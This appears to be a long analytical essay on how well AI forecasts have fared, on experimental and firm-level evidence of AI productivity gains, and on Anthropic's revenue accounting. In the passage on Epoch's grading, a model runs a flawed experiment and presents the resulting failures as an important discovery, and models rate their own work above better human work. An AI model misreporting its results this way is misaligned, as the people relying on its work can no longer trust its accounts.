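The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides one of the few scored comparisons between experts and superforecasters. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics between June and October 2022. The two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

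Both groups underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that language models actually achieved:

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
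| QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

When these are scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts average 0.50 and the superforecasters 0.77, both much worse than the score for answering 50% every time. Forecasters with a good record in geopolitics evidently still missed the rise of language models. But the three questions are so closely related that getting them all wrong is little more than one large error.

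By 2025 forecasters had mostly corrected their earlier error, at least for benchmarks. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI. Respondents expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and it scored 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI developers by a factor of about two.

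One respondent, who graded her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had made the same two mistakes, overrating test scores and underrating how useful AI would be in the real world. She noted that people usually expect forecasters to make the opposite mistakes.

The shortfall on SWE-bench Verified probably reflects flaws in the test more than limits of the models. OpenAI's audit later found faulty tasks, which may have capped legitimate scores at about 84%, so the forecast of 88% had little chance of coming true.

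The revenue error matters more for the argument about repayment. People interested enough in AI to fill in this survey expected about half the revenue that the companies took in, whereas many sceptics think AI enthusiasts overestimate sales. This is only one year's evidence about revenue, though, and a company can double its sales while losing more money.

Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 LEAP survey, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a $1 million prize. If the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts, the question has been resolved early, and a forecast of 81% gets a Brier score of 0.04 while a forecast of 30% gets 0.49 (lower is better).

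### A median date of 2050

LEAP put a carefully worded question about AGI to its members between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines the milestone as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
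- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AI would reach this milestone before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

A headline that gives "2050" without the assumption makes the panel sound more confident than it was. The chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 80% of 50%, or 40%. The chance reaches 50% only when the conditional figure reaches 62.5%, which would be some time in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions don't combine exactly.)

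The question also relies on a vote. Panel members estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so the institute doesn't have to build a test for every occupation. But a prediction of how people will vote is easy to confuse with the probability of the event itself. The institute corrected its first LEAP report after such a mix-up, as a reader noted under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

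The experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be as important as electricity, the favourite comparison of people who hold the gradual-adoption view. They gave another 35% chance that it would be more important than that, comparable to agriculture or even to the rise of humans. The panel as a whole therefore supports neither the gradual-adoption view nor the rapid-transformation view.

Its shorter-range forecasts soon looked too cautious. The median expert expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The same experts gave even odds that an AI with an 80% horizon of eight hours would arrive by 2030. That is less than one and a half doublings from Mythos Preview's level, so even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would happen in early 2027. This kind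 of error is a reason to suspect that the panel underrates the speed of progress, though it doesn't show that the 2050 forecast is wrong, since software is only a small part of that milestone.

Some people in the industry expect AGI much sooner. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that leaders of frontier labs were among those who expected it in one to four years. These leaders see new models before anyone else, but they also have much to gain if investors believe them.

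### AI 2027 and its moving dates

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might take over AI research during 2027. The year in the title was their mode, the single most likely year, but many readers took it as a prediction that this would happen in 2027. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later decades. Her mode is 2027, but her median is the end of 2029.

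When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028, and his co-authors' medians were later. Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that people think of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. That was candid, but readers could easily forget this qualification because the title was a year.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the two lead forecasters' past median dates for AGI. The forecasters are Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, who leads much of the modelling. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

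| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Forecast dates moved later in 2025, partly because of a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. Newspapers then reported that the authors had pushed back their prediction, often by comparing the old modal year with a new median. Kokotajlo's own median had moved by two or three years, and his stated medians since late 2020 had all been between 2027 and 2030.

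The dates moved earlier again in April 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons, including METR's revised test and better results from new models. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change may have been sensible, but it shows how much a forecasting model's output can depend on one person's impression of a new product.

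Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Its prediction of $18 billion for OpenAI's run-rate revenue (a short period's revenue scaled up to a year) was slightly low, as the actual figure reached about $20 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than in the scenario.

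In August they raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged. By then they had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been clearly wrong. The scenario had also wrongly predicted that the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects by then. Few forecasters publish anything as easy to check as AI 2027, and its authors deserve credit for reporting their errors. But they are still assessing their own forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues recommend independent checks on influential models like this one.

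In August, the measure of how much AI was speeding up AI research was well behind the others, although this speedup drives the whole scenario. Three months later, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of AI 2027. Such a large shift in three months means that the speedup is either changing very fast or very hard to measure, and quite possibly both.

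All the authors now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such a system would rather rely on AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

In August, the team's own model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be multiplying the pace by 1.7 or more in November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive. If METR's estimate is right, a 4% forecast has a Brier score of 0.92. The team then updated its forecast by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, which gave a median arrival date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. But when an event that a model rated very unlikely happens, the model itself may be faulty, in which case the simulations that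 match the event are a poor guide to what comes next. The team looked for a fault and reached no firm conclusion. It also tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the danger from AI seriously, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thinks forecasters were right to move to earlier dates after METR's report, though he worries that some went too far. In his view, many of them were responding to evidence they should have acted on months earlier.

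Forecasters seem to change their minds together. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), only one of the forecasters it tracks moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, markets and models. But researchers, Metaculus users and modellers all follow the same releases and often the same METR chart, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

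### Different milestones under one name

Part of the spread between published dates comes from the milestones. The effect is clearest when the same people give dates for two of them:

| Forecasters | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 |
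| | AGI as LEAP defines it | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Lifland, January 2026 | Automated Coder | early 2032 |
| | Better than top experts at virtually everything | January 2035 |

The 69-year gap in the researchers' answers is hard to defend. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires labs to build the technology and businesses to use it, but they also cite the gap as an example of how wording changes people's answers. Their review defines high-level machine intelligence in one place as outperforming humans at every task and in another as doing the work of most professions as well as a typical human. A machine could meet the second standard many years before the first.

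Small qualifications can matter just as much. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that AI's 50% time horizon will reach years or even decades by the end of 2026, but only for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Its estimate for 90% reliability is closer to hours or days.

Forecasts can differ widely even when they share a definition. In August 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same definition of an Automated Coder and the same model to predict when one would arrive. Kokotajlo gave it a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, while Lifland gave it a 90% chance of arriving by October 2070.

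The gap between LEAP's forecast and the AI 2027 team's is also too large to be explained by wording. LEAP's experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, even though LEAP defines it by a somewhat lower standard of skill than "better than top experts". The AI 2027 team gives that harder milestone a 35% to 65% chance by the end of 2027. Some of the difference comes from timing, since LEAP asked its question six months before METR's report, and some from the team's assumption that nobody slows development down.

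The rest of the disagreement is about what happens once AI can do AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the AI 2027 team treats the step from a superhuman researcher to an AI that beats experts in every field as just another research milestone. People who expect later dates usually think that step will be slow, because even a brilliant automated researcher would need data from fields outside AI, and collecting it takes time. METR studied how fast one company was improving its models, so its report is not evidence for either side about that step.

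## Whether capability turns into useful work

Forecasters mostly argue about what models will be able to do. Whether models save anyone work is a separate question, which researchers have studied at every scale from a single programming task to a whole economy. A randomised experiment can show that AI caused a change, because access to AI is assigned at random, but the result applies only to the people and tasks in the experiment. National statistics cover everyone, but so many other things affect them that AI's effect is hard to isolate. Graded work, company records and surveys of firms fall between these two extremes.

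### Programmers with and without AI

From February to June 2025, METR ran the best-known experiment. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

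The slowdown finding applies only to the tools of early 2025. The mistaken belief matters more today because it is a reason to distrust any survey in which people estimate how much time AI saves them.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results the following February.

| Group | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
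|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

An 18% cut in time means about 22% more work per hour. But both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence about the size of any improvement. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) warns against quoting the 18% as a finding, as some people have done.

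The trouble was selection bias, which arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out in a way that affects the result. An invented example shows how it works:

1. A developer has ten tasks that would each take her ten hours by hand. AI would save 5% of the time on five of them and 50% on the other five, so the average saving is 27.5%.
2. She knows that the experiment may forbid AI on any task she submits. She therefore keeps back four of the five tasks on which AI would help most.
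3. The researchers randomise the remaining six. The average saving on those is 12.5%.

The randomisation worked, and 12.5% is correct for the six tasks, but the correct figure for her work as a whole is more than twice that.

In METR's survey, 30% to 50% of the developers admitted to withholding some tasks in this way. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Developers who expected the most from AI were also the most likely to refuse to join, which had a similar effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Some participants never finished the tasks they had to do without AI. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the average time without AI came out too short, which again hid some of the benefit.

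It is harder to tell which way other flaws bias the estimates. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long the first task had taken. Some chose different kinds of work when they had agents, and an hour saved on a task that nobody would otherwise have done is worth less than an hour. On balance, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound.

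*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated how much the bias might matter. AI saved 6% of the time over the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the relevant work was missing and that the missing work resembled the most favourable results in the sample, which raised the overall saving to about 20%. This was a deliberately generous guess, because there is no way to correct for unrecorded tasks.

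Missing tasks can explain only so much, though. If half the work was missing and AI saved 6% of the time on the recorded half, it would have had to save 94% on the missing half to halve the total time. A useful gain could easily have gone unseen in the trial, but it is much less likely that these developers were working twice as fast in late 2025.

METR (2026) read the new data as a sign that recent models speed developers up materially, but called the method unreliable. It is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. The second design would stop people from withholding their best tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. As the tools improve, it gets harder to find people who will work without them. That reluctance is some evidence that the tools are useful, though the developers studied in early 2025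 also liked tools that were slowing them down.

### Marking models as if they were staff

Researchers can avoid the problem of unwilling volunteers by giving a model work that people do and grading the result. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval does this with realistic tasks from a wide range of jobs, and GPT-5.2 reached parity with human experts on it. Epoch AI admires how carefully the benchmark was made but thinks it has the same flaw as most other benchmarks, because the economic effects stayed muted even though models matched the experts.

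In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. They marked the results against the standards they expect of employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to a model. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

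Hong and colleagues point out that a score of 65% was still a failure on every task, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. The score also doesn't mean the models were 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier requirements first. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models.

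Among the newer models Hong graded in November, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. Again, no model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt. This is consistent with Epoch AI's October finding that models did worse on open-ended tasks and judgement calls than on clearly defined work such as coding. The models Hong graded also rated their own output above better work by people, so an employer can't rely on a model to check its own work.

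If Epoch marked both rounds in the same way, Fable gained 17 points in about a month without passing a single task. Under a pass-or-fail standard, a model can improve a lot before its result changes, and the result can then jump. The choice of tasks also makes "none" sound worse than it is, because dropping every task a model has mastered leaves only those it fails. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

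The Remote Labor Index uses paid freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, to measure how often a client would accept an AI's work as at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 later passed on 15.8%, so a client would still have rejected its work on about five projects in six. Some of the improvement came from better scaffolding, the software around the models.

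The same model succeeded on 3% of tasks in an even stricter test of office work. The Decoder reports that Fable 5 cost over $31 per task, so each fully solved task cost roughly $1,000. That figure overstates the cost of useful work if a half-finished task is worth something. But stronger models' failures are also harder to notice. They meet the obvious requirements and miss details that a person could find only by comparing several documents, so someone has to spend time checking for such mistakes.

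### AI inside the companies that build it

If AI saves work anywhere, it should do so at the companies that make it, where people know the tools well and pay the least for them. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published figures about their own research, and METR has studied Anthropic's. The three accounts seem to conflict, partly because they measure different things.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The figure was 23% in March. The October rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

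A success rate becomes a saving of time only after someone has checked the work. Suppose a task would take a person h hours, checking the agent's attempt takes c hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person redoes every failed task from the beginning, the expected time is

c + (1 − p) × h

Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking an AI assistant's attempt takes half an hour. If the assistant succeeds 23% of the time, the expected time to check its work and redo any failures is 2.8 hours, a saving of only 6%. At a 46% success rate, the expected time is 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. If checking takes an hour and a half, delegating takes longer on average than doing the task without the assistant, even at the higher rate. Doubling the success rate can therefore turn a nearly useless assistant into a valuable one, but only where mistakes are quick to find.

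These figures also depend on which tasks researchers choose to give the agents. The success rate will understate the agents' improvement if researchers give them harder tasks as they improve, and overstate it if researchers learn which tasks suit them. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, though OpenAI pays less than its customers do.

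Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, by another of the company's measures, agents produce more than three days of research output for each day its people work. A day of output doesn't necessarily add a day of progress, because researchers may ask agents to run experiments that they wouldn't have spent a day on themselves.

Decrypt, a news site, reported in October that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's unusually good score to more compute and organisational investment. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive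 self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

The remark doesn't have to contradict the report. He may have meant that AI helped the company release models more often, or the situation may have changed within weeks. The index could also have stayed steady even if AI helped a great deal, if research is getting harder and the company would have slowed down without AI. But he gave no figure for AI's contribution, so the index in the October report is better evidence.

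METR's study of Anthropic also looks at results, and METR did the analysis, though with Anthropic's data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If progress was unusually slow in the earlier period, the ratio makes recent progress look better than it was. The ratio falls when the calculation includes other developers' models. METR says this may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

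METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise a steady pace. That reading is hard to defend when the unreleased models are included, but outsiders can't test those models. METR also reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, so people were still doing that work.

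Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her reasoning goes like this:

1. Capability depends on compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add up. Suppose each had contributed one unit of growth a year, two in all. To reach four units while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms had contributed two thirds of the original growth, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast.
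2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the speed of discovery is proportional to √(labour × compute). With compute unchanged, going three times as fast takes nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

Cotra gets a factor of four to nine from the first two steps, allowing for uncertainty about AI's share of the acceleration. The third step raises her rough guess to ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

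The answer depends heavily on the assumed square root in the second step. If algorithms have to improve two and a half times as fast, and labour counts for more, with an exponent of 0.8 instead of 0.5, researchers need to be only about three times as fast. If labour counts for less, with an exponent of 0.3, they need to be about 21 times as fast. So the calculation shows why the factor should be larger than two, but it doesn't establish that the factor is ten.

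The match with the staff's own estimate is also weak confirmation. METR (2026) examined an earlier survey of Anthropic's employees and thought it provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were poorly framed, and people are bad at judging such things. Anthropic's staff later reportedly estimated a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called this very unlikely if it meant that AI was as good as having everyone think, write and hold meetings four times as fast.

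Anthropic also reports that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. For example, if programming takes up half of an engineer's day and AI makes it eight times faster, the engineer finishes the same day's work only about 1.8 times as fast. People can gain more by spending more time on the work that AI speeds up, and Thomas Kwa, in a July note for METR, used standard economic assumptions to argue that the code figure implies a speedup of more than two times for individual researchers.

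The three companies' accounts lack a comparison group of researchers working without AI, but they make it hard to believe that AI saves no work at all in AI research. For people outside the labs, a benchmark index rising twice as fast doesn't mean that they get twice as much useful work from AI.

### The 95% figure

Many people who think AI hasn't been worth its cost cite *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project. Headlines summarised it as "95% of AI pilots fail". The report does say that 95% of organisations were getting no return and that only about 5% of pilots had a measurable effect on profit, but its own figures support a less dramatic conclusion.

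Among organisations, 60% had looked into specialised AI tools (those built or bought for a particular job), 20% had reached the pilot stage and 5% had put one into successful use. So a quarter of those that reached the pilot stage succeeded, which is not high but is not unusual for a new kind of business software. The headline also counts the 80% that never ran a pilot as failures.

General chatbots did better. About 80% of organisations had explored or piloted them and about 40% had deployed them. The report mostly leaves them out of its success figure because they help individuals do their work and have no clear effect on profit. Employees at more than 90% of the companies were also using personal AI accounts for work, which would not show up in data on pilots.

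The definition of success is also loose. In one place the report counts a tool as successful if users or executives noticed a marked or lasting effect on productivity or profit, and in another it requires measured results six months after the pilot. The report drew on small sets of interviews and survey responses, and on a review of more than 300 public AI projects. The survey took place at industry conferences, whose visitors are not a random sample of managers. The report made no comparison with similar firms that didn't use AI. NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents, so it had a stake in the report's conclusion that firms need tools that can learn and remember.

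So the study is decent evidence that few large firms could identify a profit from specialised AI tools in the first half of 2025. It can't show that the tools didn't work, and it predates every model people now argue about.

### Firms, jobs and national output

Better surveys now exist. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) draws on nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, chosen to represent firms in general. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

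That's a small effect even as a forecast, less than half a percentage point a year. It is also a matter of opinion, and METR's first trial gives us reason to be cautious about such opinions, though the users in that trial were too optimistic.

In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) compared more than 12,000 European firms instead of asking managers what AI did for them. Successful firms may be quicker to buy new technology, so they used adoption among similar American firms to predict which European firms would adopt AI for reasons unrelated to their own success. They estimated that AI raised labour productivity by about 4% and found no sign of job losses in the short run. The method works only if whatever drives adoption in the American firms affects their European counterparts' productivity through AI alone, which is hard to verify. Still,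 an executive could miss a one-off gain of 4%, so the two studies may both be right.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average, but the records showed no significant effect on their pay or hours. Those records would not reveal the savings if workers finished their tasks 15 minutes early each day and stayed at work until their usual time.

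Jobs data give a few hints of a larger effect. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations. Neither study settles the cause, because interest rates and earlier over-hiring affected some of the same occupations, especially software development. A fall in junior hiring also wouldn't prove that AI does the work well, since managers may stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do next year.

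National productivity is the broadest measure and the hardest to interpret. Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that American output per hour grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He sees this as a sign that the gains from AI have begun to arrive. He may be right, but output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment of any kind or when low-productivity businesses close, and one year of growth is too little to establish a trend. So few of the surveyed executives had noticed any effect from AI that it is hard to credit AI with most of the increase.

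### How long a gain can stay hidden

A real gain can take years to appear in such figures, partly because it can be small compared with their normal variation. If people use AI for a fifth of all working hours and it saves a tenth of the time in those hours, the economy saves 2% of its labour. Spread over five years of adoption, that adds 0.4 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, which often moves by more than a full point from one year to the next.

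New technology can even make productivity look worse at first. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Suppose a firm with 100 workers takes five of them off their usual jobs to redesign its processes around AI. The new processes are a valuable asset, but statisticians don't count them as output, so they record the same 100 workers producing 5% less. Later the five go back to work and the firm produces 10% more than it originally did. The fall and rise form a J. This applies the gradual-adoption argument to productivity statistics, and factories went through something similar with electricity.

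In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s. People who urge patience with AI usually cite this precedent, but they mention less often that the faster growth lasted only about a decade.

People could use the same argument to defend a technology that never delivers anything, unless they say what should happen in the meantime. On the J-curve account, the firms that reorganised earliest should recover first and pull ahead of similar firms that didn't reorganise. If heavy users of AI look no different from light users after several years, delay no longer explains the figures. Each firm also finishes reorganising eventually, and then either the extra output appears or the investment was a waste.

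Even without a firm deadline, each disappointing year should lower confidence that AI will bring a large gain. Suppose someone thinks such a gain is as likely as not. She judges that a year with no visible effect has a 60% chance if the gain is real but slow, and a 95% chance if there is no gain. One such year lowers her odds from 1:1 to about 0.63:1. Five in a row lower them to about 0.1:1, a probability of 9%. This calculation lowers her odds too much because it treats the years as independent, when a slow first year makes a slow second year more likely. But a believer's confidence should stay the same only if she thinks a year with no visible effect is just as likely with a large gain on the way as without one.

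Current tools are also newer than many people assume. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but agents that can finish a day's work are hardly a year old, and most of the firm-level data describe earlier models. Flat figures up to 2025 are therefore weak evidence against the tools of late 2026. The evidence will be stronger if the figures for 2027 and 2028 are also flat, particularly among the firms that adopted agents first.

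## What AI companies' revenue and loss figures measure

Payments are easier to count than productivity, and one frontier lab's revenue and spending have been public since October 2026, when Anthropic published a prospectus before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. Sceptics and enthusiasts both quote the prospectus. The Register's report, reproduced in part in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), opened with a six-month loss of $80.7 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) states that "Anthropic is profitable". Both accounts cover the same six months and use correct figures.

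### Run-rate and recognised revenue

Recognised revenue is what accounting rules allow a company to record for a period that has ended. If a customer pays $1,200 in January for a year's subscription, the company records $100 each month as it provides the service. A run-rate scales up a shorter period instead, and Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, gives Anthropic's formula:

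run-rate = 13 × (usage fees in the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

Anthropic's run-rate on 31 October was about $81 billion. Its recognised revenue for July to September was $16.956 billion, or $67.8 billion a year when multiplied by four. Both figures can be correct because they cover different periods. Anthropic averaged about $5.65 billion a month over the quarter, and the run-rate implies about $6.75 billion for October. Sales had to grow by about 9% a month from mid-August to mid-October to reach that level, which is slower than the growth of nearly 14% a month between the second and third quarters.

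The gap is wider over a full year. 董 (2026), in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏*, a Chinese article that relays Bloomberg's reporting, puts Anthropic's revenue for 2025 at about $4.6 billion, although its run-rate had passed $9 billion by then. OpenAI expects a similar gap this year, with about $35 billion of revenue and a run-rate of around $70 billion by the end of December. A twofold difference can look like a trick, but fast growth is enough to produce it. If revenue grows smoothly by a factor of G during a year, then

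revenue for the year = run-rate at year-end × (G − 1) / (G × ln G)

A company that doubles its sales in a year records revenue equal to 72% of its run-rate at the end of that year, and one that quintuples them records half. Anthropic's $9 billion run-rate was about twice its recorded revenue, but it did not overstate the revenue that followed. The company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

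The formula can mislead when sales stop growing. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage and a smaller part from subscriptions. Customers who pay by use can cut their spending immediately, and the formula multiplies a month's revenue by 13 even if the month was unusually weak. Anthropic warns that holidays can affect the figure, that nobody has independently verified it, and that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

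The run-rate can also include fees from customers that Anthropic later finds were breaking its rules. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's estimate that such customers supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue this year. The same share of the $81 billion run-rate would be $4 billion to $6 billion. Recognised revenue follows stricter accounting rules, though the third-quarter accounts were also unaudited.

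A run-rate leaked to the press is even less reliable, because readers may not learn its date or formula. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's figure at $50 billion in early October, whereas earlier reports had said about $70 billion. OpenAI expected to approach $70 billion by the end of the year, so someone may have mistaken a forecast for a current figure.

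### A slower third quarter

Anthropic's first filing covered figures up to the end of June. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the figures the company added on 2 November, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the growth rates and margins.

| | January–March 2026 | April–June | July–September |
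|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth on previous quarter | about 130% | 144% | 47% |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.67 billion | +$0.97 billion | −$0.57 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

(The first-quarter revenue and operating loss come from subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals. The growth rate of 130% is rougher, because it relies on a rounded revenue figure for 2025.)

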